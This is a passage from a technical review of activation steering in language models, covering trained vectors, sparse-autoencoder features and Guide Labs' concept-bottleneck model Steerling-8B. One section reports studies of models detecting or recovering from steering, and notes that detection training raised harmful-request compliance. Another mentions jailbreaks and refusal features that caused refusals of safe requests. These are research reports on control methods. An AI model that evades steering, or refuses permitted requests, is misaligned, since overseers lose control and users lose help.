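In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it before deployment. This works much like inoculation prompting, with the vector in place of the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses the method as a point of comparison, added the vector at every token and found that a strength of 5 worked better than 1, the only other strength it tried.

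The toy model with fifty short, polite answers shows the benefit and a possible drawback. It fitted the examples when its preferences for politeness and brevity added up to 2, and training raised each to 1. If a vector supplies 1 unit of brevity during training, the learned preferences need to add up to only 1, so each reaches 0.5. Once the vector is removed, the model picks the shorter of two equally polite answers 62% of the time instead of 73%. But its preference for politeness is also halved, because every example showed both traits.

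This side effect may be smaller with real training data, which are more varied, but it isn't limited to the toy model. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mentions a case in which inoculation prompting, a related method, suppressed a trait that the developers wanted. Developers using either method should therefore check that the intended trait is still there and that the unwanted one is gone.

### Models that notice or resist steering

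A model that could detect steering might behave differently when steered. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) asked seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters whether anyone had added a concept to their activations. Without special training, none detected more than 8.1% of the additions. Lindsey's earlier test on Anthropic's Claude models also found detection unreliable.

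After fine-tuning, however, the best model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, detected 95.5% of additions, named the right concept in 71.2% of cases and raised no false alarms. But Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters detected vectors made by other methods only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the vectors it was trained on.

Learning to detect steering didn't help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering often made the originals incoherent, while the trained versions stayed fluent and answered wrongly. Detection training also raised the unsteered Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%.

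McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model can sometimes recover without such training. They asked five models to explain everyday topics while using directions from sparse autoencoders to steer the models towards unrelated concepts. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

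Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered replies and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in less than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 unsteered replies. Size may explain the difference, but Llama-3.3-70B was also trained differently from the others, and the count excluded recoveries that the model didn't announce.

The model's own off-topic text probably caused the restarts, rather than any detection of the change in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues began the unsteered model's response with off-topic text, it corrected itself even more often than the steered model. After a restart, though, the steered model stayed on topic better than the preceding text alone could explain.

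A recovery rate of 3.8% is a minor obstacle for someone who wants to change tone or length, and slightly more formal prose contains no obvious mistake for the model to correct. However, an instruction to stop and return to the subject when going off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%, so an ordinary request to stay on topic might weaken a steering vector that someone else has added.

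## Learned interventions and dictionary features

A difference of means measures how the model's activations differ between two sets of texts, but not how the vector affects the output. To find better directions, some researchers train the vector for its effect on the output, much as fine-tuning trains weights. Others break activations down into many small features, without labelled examples, and then steer with the features that match the property.

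### Training the vector on its effect

The simplest trained vector uses the imitation loss from fine-tuning. The weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a vector w, added to the activations, until answers with the property become as probable as possible. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for control methods, extended this to rank-one representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), in which the same direction has to both detect a concept and produce it. During training, the method reads the concept's level a at each token, then adds w to every token in proportion to the average of the k highest levels:

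$$a_i=\max(0,\;h_i\cdot w),\qquad h_i'=h_i+\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}a_j\Big)\,w$$

If four tokens have levels 5, 3, 1 and 0 and k is 2, the edit adds 4w to each of them. Training minimises

$$L=-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x;h')+\lambda\sum_{i\notin\text{top }k}a_i$$

The first term of the training loss favours a vector w that makes the example answers likely. The second penalises readings outside the top k, so that w responds to only a few tokens. Each concept needs 144 examples, half of which contain the concept. After training, an engineer adds w at a chosen strength, like any other steering vector.

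This loss raises the probability of an answer with the concept but never compares it with the answer the model would otherwise have given. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, add that comparison in a method called reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each instruction x comes with two answers, y⁺ with the concept and y⁰ without it. Let ℓ(y) be the average log-probability per token of an answer under the edited model. Training alternates between two edits. One adds w at a randomly chosen positive strength. The other removes the part of the activation that points along w, as concept ablation does, but leaves activations that point away from w unchanged. The preferred answer is y⁺ under the first edit and y⁰ under the second:

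$$\Delta_{\text{add}}=\beta\,\ell_{\text{add}}(y^+)-\ell_{\text{add}}(y^0),\qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}}=\beta'\,\ell_{\text{remove}}(y^0)-\ell_{\text{remove}}(y^+)$$

Training minimises −log σ(Δ_add) − log σ(Δ_remove), where σ is the logistic function. This optimises one vector both to introduce a concept and to suppress it.

An earlier preference method, BiPO, measures each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this suits steering poorly, because the unsteered model would hardly ever mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. RePS uses the unsteered model only to set the weights. The weight on the answer with the concept (y⁺) is β, which is the log-probability of the answer without it (y⁰) minus that of y⁺, with a minimum of 1. If these log-probabilities are −50 and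 −60, β is 10 and y⁺ counts ten times as much as y⁰, so training mainly makes y⁺ more likely. When the researchers used their vectors to suppress concepts, the vectors still worked against jailbreak prompts that got around written instructions.

ReFT-r1 and RePS need a new training run for every concept. *HyperSteer* (2025) instead trains a second network to generate the vector from a text description of the desired change. Training again uses the imitation loss, computed on the main model's answers with the vector added. In the best version, the second network also takes the main model's activations for the user's prompt as input, so the same description can produce different vectors for different prompts.

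None of these three objectives contains a term for side effects, so a trained vector can also encode other properties the example answers share, as a difference of means does.

### What a prompt does to activations

Prompting also changes activations, so one can measure what it does and try to copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, let a model answer with an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be sycophantic. They then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. At each token i of the answer, the difference between the two activations is the instruction's contribution:

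$$\Delta_i=h_i^{\text{with instruction}}-h_i^{\text{without instruction}}$$

An ordinary steering vector would reproduce this contribution exactly if Δ had the same direction and length at every token. But the length of Δ was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic or not, and close to zero at many other tokens.

The instruction's contribution also varied by layer, and in some layers it added almost nothing new except at the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer chosen for single-layer steering was either the last one with a large new contribution or the one after it. Engineers usually find the steering layer by trial, so this measurement might shorten the search.

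Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement for the prompt keeps one direction z but lets the strength depend on the activation:

$$h_i'=h_i+\alpha\,\max(0,\;h_i\cdot w+b)\,z$$

Suppose h·w + b equals −0.5, 0.2 and 3 at three tokens. With α = 1, the edit adds nothing to the first token, 0.2z to the second and 3z to the third. The vector w determines where the edit acts and z determines what it adds, whereas ReFT-r1 uses one vector for both.

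They trained the edit in two ways. One minimises the squared difference from the prompted activations in the edited layer and all later layers. The other maximises the probability of the prompted answer without matching the activations. In the tests on character traits, both methods used only answers that a judge model had rated as coherent and showing the trait. The edit therefore copies only successful prompting, so it could do better than the prompt itself.

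On three character traits in Llama-3.2-3B, prompting reached an average trait score of 91.5 out of 100. At the same coherence, a difference-of-means vector applied at one layer reached 28.9, while a vector trained to copy the prompted activations reached 57.4 with constant strength and 66.8 with varying strength. When applied at every layer, the trained vector scored 95.8 with constant strength and 92.5 with varying strength. Varying the strength clearly helps at a single layer, but training and the additional layers closed most of the gap to prompting.

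Learned edits can closely copy a prompt's effect on activations. In the sycophancy test, from the tenth layer onwards, the all-layer edit with varying strength matched the prompted activations better than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did. Single-layer edits left the activations at the edited layer further from the prompted ones than no edit did. Later layers partly corrected this, and the pattern of strong and weak changes began to resemble that of a prompt.

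A single direction is not enough for some instructions. On format rules, the single-layer edit trained on answers achieved 55% to 66% compliance in four models, compared with 20% to 39% for Stolfo and colleagues' vectors and 62% to 86% for the written rule. The version trained to copy activations did much worse, and for several kinds of rule its error barely fell during training. Some rules also include a detail, such as the number in "write three sections", that a single vector for "sections" does not specify.

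### Editing one token and then stopping

An instruction sits at the start of the text, yet it affects everything that follows. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether steering could work the same way. Their analysis concerns a single attention head, a part of a layer through which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token j supplies a value v_j and receives a weight a_j, which depends on how well it fits the token doing the reading. The head's output is the weighted average

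$$o=\frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose the last word of a request has weight 1 and value 0.2, an added instruction word has weight 3 and value 1, and the rest of the text has weight 6 and value 0. The output is the weighted average, (0.2 + 3)/10 = 0.32. An engineer can remove the instruction word and get the same output by changing the last word's activation so that its weight is 4 and its value is 0.8. The output is then (4 × 0.8)/10 = 0.32.

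Zhu and Zhu prove that such an edit exists whenever some change to the activation can change the attention weight without changing the value. The match is less certain for later tokens, because attention weights also depend on each token's query. The same edit stays exact for a certain set of queries, and outside that set the possible error grows in proportion to the distance from it. In their measurements, longer instructions or edits at more tokens generally made the match worse. The proof covers one attention head at one layer with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't show that a vector can replace a prompt in a whole model.

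It did lead to an experiment called prefix steering. The researchers applied ordinary steering vectors at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next few tokens, then let the model write without further edits. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering for one or five tokens often kept much of the control achieved by steering at every token, and it reduced accuracy on knowledge and mathematics tests by less.

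The refusals are weak evidence that editing one token has a lasting effect, since a model that opens with "Sorry" will probably go on to refuse because of that word alone. The formatting results are stronger evidence, because the final answer comes only after the reasoning. Even for formatting, Zhu and Zhu can't say whether the effect travels through the edited token's stored activations or through the text the model writes next. They also tried additive strengths of only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, so steering at every token may work better at a strength between these.

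Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, while steering did better on refusals and on giving the answer in plain text. Models tend to box mathematical answers anyway, and steering may be most useful when an instruction goes against such a tendency, as the plain-text one does.

The two studies are compatible because they examined different parts of the same process. A model processes the tokens of an instruction, and every later token can read from them. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the resulting changes at the later tokens, while Zhu and Zhu changed something that those tokens read. A prompt is, in effect, an activation edit that the model computes itself, with a separate direction and strength for each token and layer. A steering vector is a much simpler approximation of that edit.

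If that is right, an edit copied from a prompt should also have the prompt's side effects. For example, an instruction to write harder prose tends to make text more formal, so an edit copied from it would too. To prevent this, a developer could keep only the training answers in which formality stayed constant, but neither study did this.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the properties that a difference of means mixes. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few dictionary features:

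$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes a level for each feature, and here σ is a function that sets most of the levels to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their levels. In the standard version, training minimises

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

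The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes a high total of the levels. A typical dictionary for a small model has about 16,000 features, of which perhaps 50 to 800 are active at each token.

Training produces the features without names. To label a feature, a program collects the texts that activate it most, and a language model describes what they have in common. A judge model can test the label by using it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The label therefore describes when the feature is active, and this procedure doesn't test what happens when an engineer increases the feature's activation.

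Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0) and level 2, and feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8) and level 1. With no bias, the reconstruction is 2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Increasing A's level by 3 adds (3, 0) at every token. Clamping the level to 5 adds only the difference between 5 and the level at that token, which here also gives (3, 0). If the true activation was (2.7, 0.8), the reconstruction is missing (0.1, 0). Replacing the activation with the altered reconstruction loses this remainder, whereas adding only the change to the original activation keeps it.

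There is some evidence that sparsity reduces side effects. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared a sparse autoencoder with an otherwise identical one that was not trained to be sparse. Both could move activations to the intended class, but the sparse one moved them less relative to the other classes. The paper measured this effect in activations, not in the finished text.

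### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Anthropic showed that amplifying one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. A few months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political views, out of a dictionary of millions, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, general knowledge scores changed little for any feature. Outside that range, scores fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable.

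Even within the usable range, the effects were hard to predict from the labels. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the measured gender bias by 10%, perhaps because the model brought gender into more of its answers. It also raised age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. A feature for opposition to abortion made anti-immigration answers 21.6% more common, while the feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

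Some features reduced bias. For example, amplifying one labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the same test. But in a preliminary comparison, prompting had intended and unintended effects similar to those of feature steering. Each score came from only ten sampled answers per question, so the smaller differences may be noise.

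*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar side effects in Phi-3 Mini. Steering with refusal features made the model refuse safe requests more often. It also lowered scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning, even though the model refused none of the test questions.

### Capability and behaviour in 2026

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that picks features automatically. From a request such as "be funny", it writes examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each. The researchers combined 14 such requests with 171 exam questions from MMLU and asked two Llama models to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence on scales that run up to 5:

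| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Prompting did no damage, but it also changed very little. In the larger model, it raised the behaviour score by 0.02 over making no request, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.48. The effect of prompting was small partly because exam answers are already professional and analytical, so there was almost nothing to change for several of the requests.

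Auto Steer reduced accuracy most for behaviours that exam answers normally lack. When the request was to be educational and accessible, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Answers without the required answer tag counted as wrong, so missing tags may explain some of this drop. The behaviour scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, so steering tended to work completely or not at all, which makes it of little use to someone who wants slightly more of a property.

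The study used only the default strength. The damage was smaller in the larger model, which could mean the default was too strong for the smaller one. Anthropic's results suggest that a weaker setting might have kept some of the effect with less damage, but these data don't show how much.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

The encoder determines when a feature is active, the decoder determines what amplifying the feature adds to the activations, and the later layers determine how that addition affects the text. Training rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that features trained this way are not necessarily useful for steering.

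*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature carries information about the input, which the model uses to predict what comes next. By contrast, amplifying a feature in layer 22 made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair at the right strength and repeat "hair" endlessly at a higher one.

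To tell the two kinds apart, Arad and colleagues multiplied each feature's direction by the model's final matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature most directly promotes. They then computed two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature which are also among those 20.
- The output score measures how much the best-placed of the 20 tokens rises in rank and probability when one amplifies the feature after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

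The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while the "hair" feature has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and few had both. Because labels come from the texts that activate a feature, an engineer who searches the labels for "primary" will tend to find a feature that detects the word in the input but has little effect on the output.

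### Which ways of selecting features help

Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores improves steering two to three times, but this compares their results with scores from the original AxBench paper. The score rose by 86% at one layer and 21% at another compared with their own run without the filter. The filtered average also seems to cover only concepts whose feature passed, so it doesn't apply to concepts without a good feature.

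The output score is also limited for properties such as reading difficulty, because it is higher for features that promote particular words. A concept such as "hair" has an obvious set of related words, but the difficulty of prose depends on sentence length and hundreds of separate word choices.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether dictionaries with more accurate labels steer better. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three small models. The rank correlation between label accuracy and steering performance was 0.298, so the dictionary with more accurate labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. Among these features, label accuracy no longer predicted steering performance.

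Their selection rule beat the output score, but by less than the reported 52.52%, which is the difference between two gains that were each measured against no selection. The average steering scores themselves rose by 13% to 41%, depending on the model. For each dictionary, the researchers also tried several groups of features and kept the one that steered best, which favours high scores. A large change in the next token shows that a feature has an effect, but not that the effect matches its label.

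Other methods combine several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding similar features to the selected ones improves steering. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares each feature's average activation in texts that show the behaviour with its average in neutral texts, then builds a direction from the features that differ most.

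For the committee paragraph, this last method could pick up formality along with difficulty, as a difference of means does. But the engineer gets a list of labelled features instead of a single mixed vector, and can leave out the ones for formality. The labels don't show whether amplifying the remaining features would raise only the difficulty, so the engineer would still have to measure both properties in the rewritten text.

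## Models built around named concepts

Developers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts before training, whereas dictionary features are labeled only afterward. They train the model to compute its output through units that represent those concepts. If one unit represented reading difficulty and another represented formality, a user could in principle make a paragraph harder to read by raising the first unit's value and keeping the second's fixed.

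### The argument for designing control in

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, written for the company Guide Labs, Nguyen (2026) makes a more detailed case than Amo Alonso and Pavone for building control into the architecture. Guide Labs offers such a model to business partners, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Nguyen argues that for reliable, fine-grained control "the model has to be designed for it". Adversarial users can override prompts, and fine-tuning that suppresses one behaviour can damage others. Steering with directions found after training may fail because the model never had a separate direction for the property.

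*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical paper, develops this last point. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing makes a model keep formality in one place. A classifier may detect formality in the activations even if the model doesn't use that information to write. Two models with equal accuracy can also differ internally, so a direction found in one training run may not exist in the next. The paper therefore recommends that the model compute its output from the concept units, that training include the kinds of edits users will make, and that each label correctly describe its unit. The named and unnamed units together should also account for most of each prediction.

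The criticism fits several results on dictionary features. For example, a feature for "primary" made a model repeat "school". But built-in units don't necessarily work better, and only tests can show whether they do.

### Concept bottlenecks in image generators

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, divide an image generator into three parts. The first computes a vector h, the second turns h into concept units, and the third turns the units into a picture. For each concept i, such as smiling, the middle part computes a vector for "present", a vector for "absent" and a probability c that the concept is present. It then mixes the two vectors:

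$$w_i=c_i\,w_i^{+}+(1-c_i)\,w_i^{-}$$

If the two vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1) and c is 0.25, the mixture is (0.5, 0.75). A user who wants a smile sets c to 1, which gives (2, 0), and the third part draws the picture from that vector.

No list of concepts covers everything in a face, so an extra, unnamed vector carries what the labels miss. Training minimises three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{concept}}+\beta\,L_{\text{orth}}$$

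The task loss is the generator's usual one. The concept loss penalises probabilities that disagree with the labels of the training pictures. The orthogonality loss is the average absolute cosine similarity between the named vectors and the unnamed one. It is meant to stop the unnamed vector from repeating information about smiles, because the third part could use that information to draw the smile and ignore the smile unit.

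Keeping the vectors at right angles doesn't fully prevent the unnamed vector from encoding a named concept. Suppose the smile vector always lies along the first axis, while the unnamed vector is (0, 1) for smiling faces and (0, −1) for the rest. The orthogonality loss is zero, but the unnamed vector still shows which faces are smiling.

To test control, Ismail and colleagues collected generated faces in which a classifier didn't find a given concept, switched the concept on, and ran the classifier again. They used three kinds of generator: diffusion models, generative adversarial networks (which learn by trying to fool a second network) and variational autoencoders (which learn to compress pictures and rebuild them). These are the success rates, with the best conventional method of conditioning for comparison:

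| Generator | Conventional, 8 concepts | Bottleneck, 8 concepts | Conventional, 40 concepts | Bottleneck, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network | 9.2% | 25.6% | 2.9% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion model | 7.2% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.9% | 16.3% | 5.3% | 15.5% |

The bottleneck was two to eight times as effective as the conventional methods, and its effectiveness fell only slightly as the number of concepts grew. But even the best version failed on about three faces in four. For diffusion models, the conventional methods included classifier-free guidance, which works well in many larger generators, so its low score here may be partly due to the small models. The measure also doesn't account for side effects. A face that gains a smile but also looks thirty years older still counts as a success.

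With 8 concepts, the adversarial network's success fell from 25.6% to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss and to 16.5% without the unnamed vector. Removing the unnamed vector also raised the Fréchet distance (lower is better) to 44.1, compared with about 9 for the complete bottleneck models, because the generator needed that vector to represent features outside the named concepts.

This design requires training pictures labelled with concepts, and the labelling is laborious. In 2025 Akshay Kulkarni and colleagues showed that a bottleneck can instead be added to a generator that is already trained. They freeze the generator and insert a small network that converts one of its internal vectors into concepts and back. They train this network on the generator's own pictures, labelled by another model. They report results about 25% better on average than earlier work, with training 4 to 15 times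 faster. If bottlenecks added after training steer this well, that is evidence against the claim that a model must be designed for control from the start.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, applies the idea to text. It is a diffusion language model with about 8 billion weights. It starts from a block of 64 masked positions, predicts all of them at once, fixes the token it is most confident about, and repeats this until the block is full. The concept bottleneck comes after the last transformer layer, where it splits the activation h into three parts:

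$$h=\sum_i k_i K_i+\sum_j u_j U_j+\varepsilon$$

Here k is the level of a named concept, between 0 and 1, and K is the concept's direction. The letters u and U stand for the same things in unnamed units, and ε is whatever remains. The logit of a token y is the product of h with that token's vector W, so it splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

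If a formality concept has level 0.8 and the dot product of its direction with the vector for "purchase" is 2, the concept adds 1.6 to that word's logit. Lowering the level to 0.3 reduces the logit by exactly 1.0 if nothing else changes.

The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed units. Madsen and colleagues had a language model attach free-form tags to 44 million passages, grouped similar tags into clusters, and had a language model name each cluster. A smaller model then labelled the training corpus, passage by passage. These labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so training combines the levels at the individual tokens:

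$$k^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

If a concept's levels at three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the combined level is 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.2)(1 − 0) = 0.6. The concept loss compares this value with the label.

### Adding, removing and combining concepts

To amplify a concept, the software adds its direction to the activations at masked positions only, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The effect therefore fades as the block fills up. If e is the direction scaled to length 1, the strength is

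$$\gamma=\frac{\tau}{\max_y\,(e\cdot W_y)}$$

where τ is the same for all concepts. With τ = 4, a direction that raises its favourite token's logit by 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 8, and one that raises it by 2 gets a strength of 2. This equalises the largest direct push on any single token. It doesn't equalise the amount of the concept in the finished text.

Suppression subtracts the concept's direction and also lowers the logits of tokens that the concept favours. Subtracting the concept's entire contribution to the logits would also make tokens that point away from the concept more likely. When Madsen and colleagues did this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore subtract the contribution only where it is positive.

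To combine concepts, the software adds their directions and rescales the sum to length 1. If two concepts' directions are at right angles, each concept gets 71% of the push it would get alone at the same strength. Nguyen calls such operations "concept algebra" and demonstrates them with examples. In one, the model continues a prompt with advice on installing computer games unless a user steers it towards another subject.

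### What the design costs in capability

The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3, with a mean of 57.8. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, while five other models had a mean of 45.4. All the comparison models are old by the standards of late 2026.

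The models compared with Steerling-8B also differ from it in data and design, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much of the gap comes from the concepts. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the bottleneck on the same data. They conclude that the bottleneck reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. The smallest models complicate this comparison, because concept units made up about 89% of the weights in a 10-million-weight model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

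### Steering compared with no steering, and with a prompt

Nguyen tested amplification on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, and a Mistral language model rated the 2,000 texts. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the average quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Madsen and colleagues describe a later test with a similar judge, in which both scores run from 0 to 2 and a concept score of 1 means that the concept is present but weak or indirect. If Nguyen's test used the same scale, as its figures suggest, the typical text probably expressed the concept only weakly, although the average could also combine some clear successes with many failures.

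The only comparison in that test was with no steering, on a base model without instruction training. The result shows that the concept directions do something, but a prompt might have done as well. Madsen and colleagues later included a prompt, which gave the concept's name and description, in a test of 72 concepts on a version from late in the model's first training stage:

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
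|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, no control | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First stage, prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| First stage, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly, but the prompt had the better balance. Texts without any control scored 1.108 for quality. Steering lowered that score by 0.136 and the prompt raised it by more, so most of the difference in quality between the two methods came from the prompt's improvement.

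About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, which is a more serious problem for the argument from design. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which never included injected concepts. Named units and a linear last step were therefore not enough to make steering work, and the developers also had to train the model to respond to it.

They did this in four short phases of the next training stage, using passages with a concept label on each relevant token. One loss trained the model to activate the injected concept. Another trained it to give more probability to words unusually common in texts about that concept. In a small trial, adding these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving quality, and left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

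After the full training stage, steering scored 1.148, close to the prompt's earlier score of 1.156. But that stage also greatly improved the model's general ability, so the prompt would probably have scored higher after it too.

### Properties without a label

Of the 33,732 labels, about 33,600 describe content and only about 80 describe tone, so concepts drawn at random are nearly all subjects, such as tenancy law. These tests show whether a text discusses a subject, but provide little evidence of whether its formality rises by the requested amount. Training on typical words could also make difficulty and formality change together again.

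If a property has no labeled concept, users have to control it through a related concept. In an example Guide Labs gives from its chat service, Clarity, the model described a computer scientist as a man. Suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. The name doesn't suggest gender, so a user looking for a gender concept might not have found it. One example also isn't enough to show what else the suppression changes. The company concedes that users can often amplify a concept by changing the prompt, but it considers suppression harder to achieve that way.

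The unnamed units are part of the developers' answer. Guide Labs reports that some of them represent recognisable things, including British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. But someone had to identify these after training, as with dictionary features. The company replies that its model learned to keep its representations separate, which makes each unit's meaning less ambiguous. Madsen and colleagues also want future concept libraries to grow as users add and check concepts.

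### Whether a label describes its unit

Madsen and colleagues checked the names in two ways. First, people saw words typical of the passages with a given concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. Across 34 concepts, the automatic names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These ratings show that the names suit the text, but they don't test the model's units. To test those, a judge model compared each name with the tokens that the concept's direction most promotes, and its ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5. A name checked this way is more useful for control than a label based only on the texts that activate a feature, because the check concerns the effect on the output.

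A unit can match its label and also encode another property. The paper's example is a "sports" unit that also encodes gender, so a user who adds sports content also changes gender. During the first training stage, the developers limited this leakage by often replacing the model's own concept levels with the correct labels. They phased this out in the next stage because no labels are available when people use the model.

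### Information outside the named concepts

The formula for the logits is exact only because ε is defined as the remainder, so any list of directions, even random ones, would give an equally exact sum. The important quantity is how much of each prediction comes from the concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept units account for 88% of the total size of the contributions, or 89% after instruction training. This figure counts named and unnamed units together, so a logit with 0.1 from named concepts, 0.8 from unnamed units and 0.1 from the remainder would score 90%.

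Removing the remainder from a model with about 1.5 billion weights lowered its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning from about 36% to 31%, so the developers kept the remainder. During training they switch it off at random, which discourages the model from relying on it.

Another loss discourages the unnamed units from varying with the named ones. It would penalize the hidden smile example, where the unnamed vector changes sign with the concept. But it measures only linear dependence, and overlap increased again during instruction training, when the loss rose from 1.546 to 2.863.

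Tokens exchange information in the transformer layers, and the bottleneck acts after the last of these layers. Words elsewhere in the text can therefore influence a prediction without first passing through named concepts. The names describe the result of the layers' computation just before the model picks a token.

### From one logit to a whole text

The linear formula predicts how an edit at the bottleneck changes the logits at one step. Once the model has fixed a token, it recomputes all the remaining positions from the new text through nonlinear layers. Amplification also enters before the bottleneck and passes through several nonlinear layers, so even its effect on the next logits isn't a simple sum. As a result, nobody can calculate from the formula how many school grades a given strength will add to the committee paragraph. Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to specified questions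 about individual predictions and don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

Guide Labs' strongest claim about whole answers is that concept control reduced harmful answers to a set of dangerous prompts from 80% to 29%. The company suppressed concepts linked to harm and copied the concept levels of the reply "I cannot help with that". It says this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA, so the difference between models may explain some or all of the gap. Guide Labs doesn't report how often the controlled model refused harmless requests, and it says it has only begun to test how reliable the approach is.

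An outside test was much less favourable. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to identify medical messages that needed urgent attention. In the physician-written cases, it missed 85 hazards and caught 47. They then changed the levels of 20 concepts associated with each kind of hazard. The setting they report as best, which oddly switched the hazard concepts off, corrected 17 of the missed hazards but lost 25 that the model had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference was not statistically significant.

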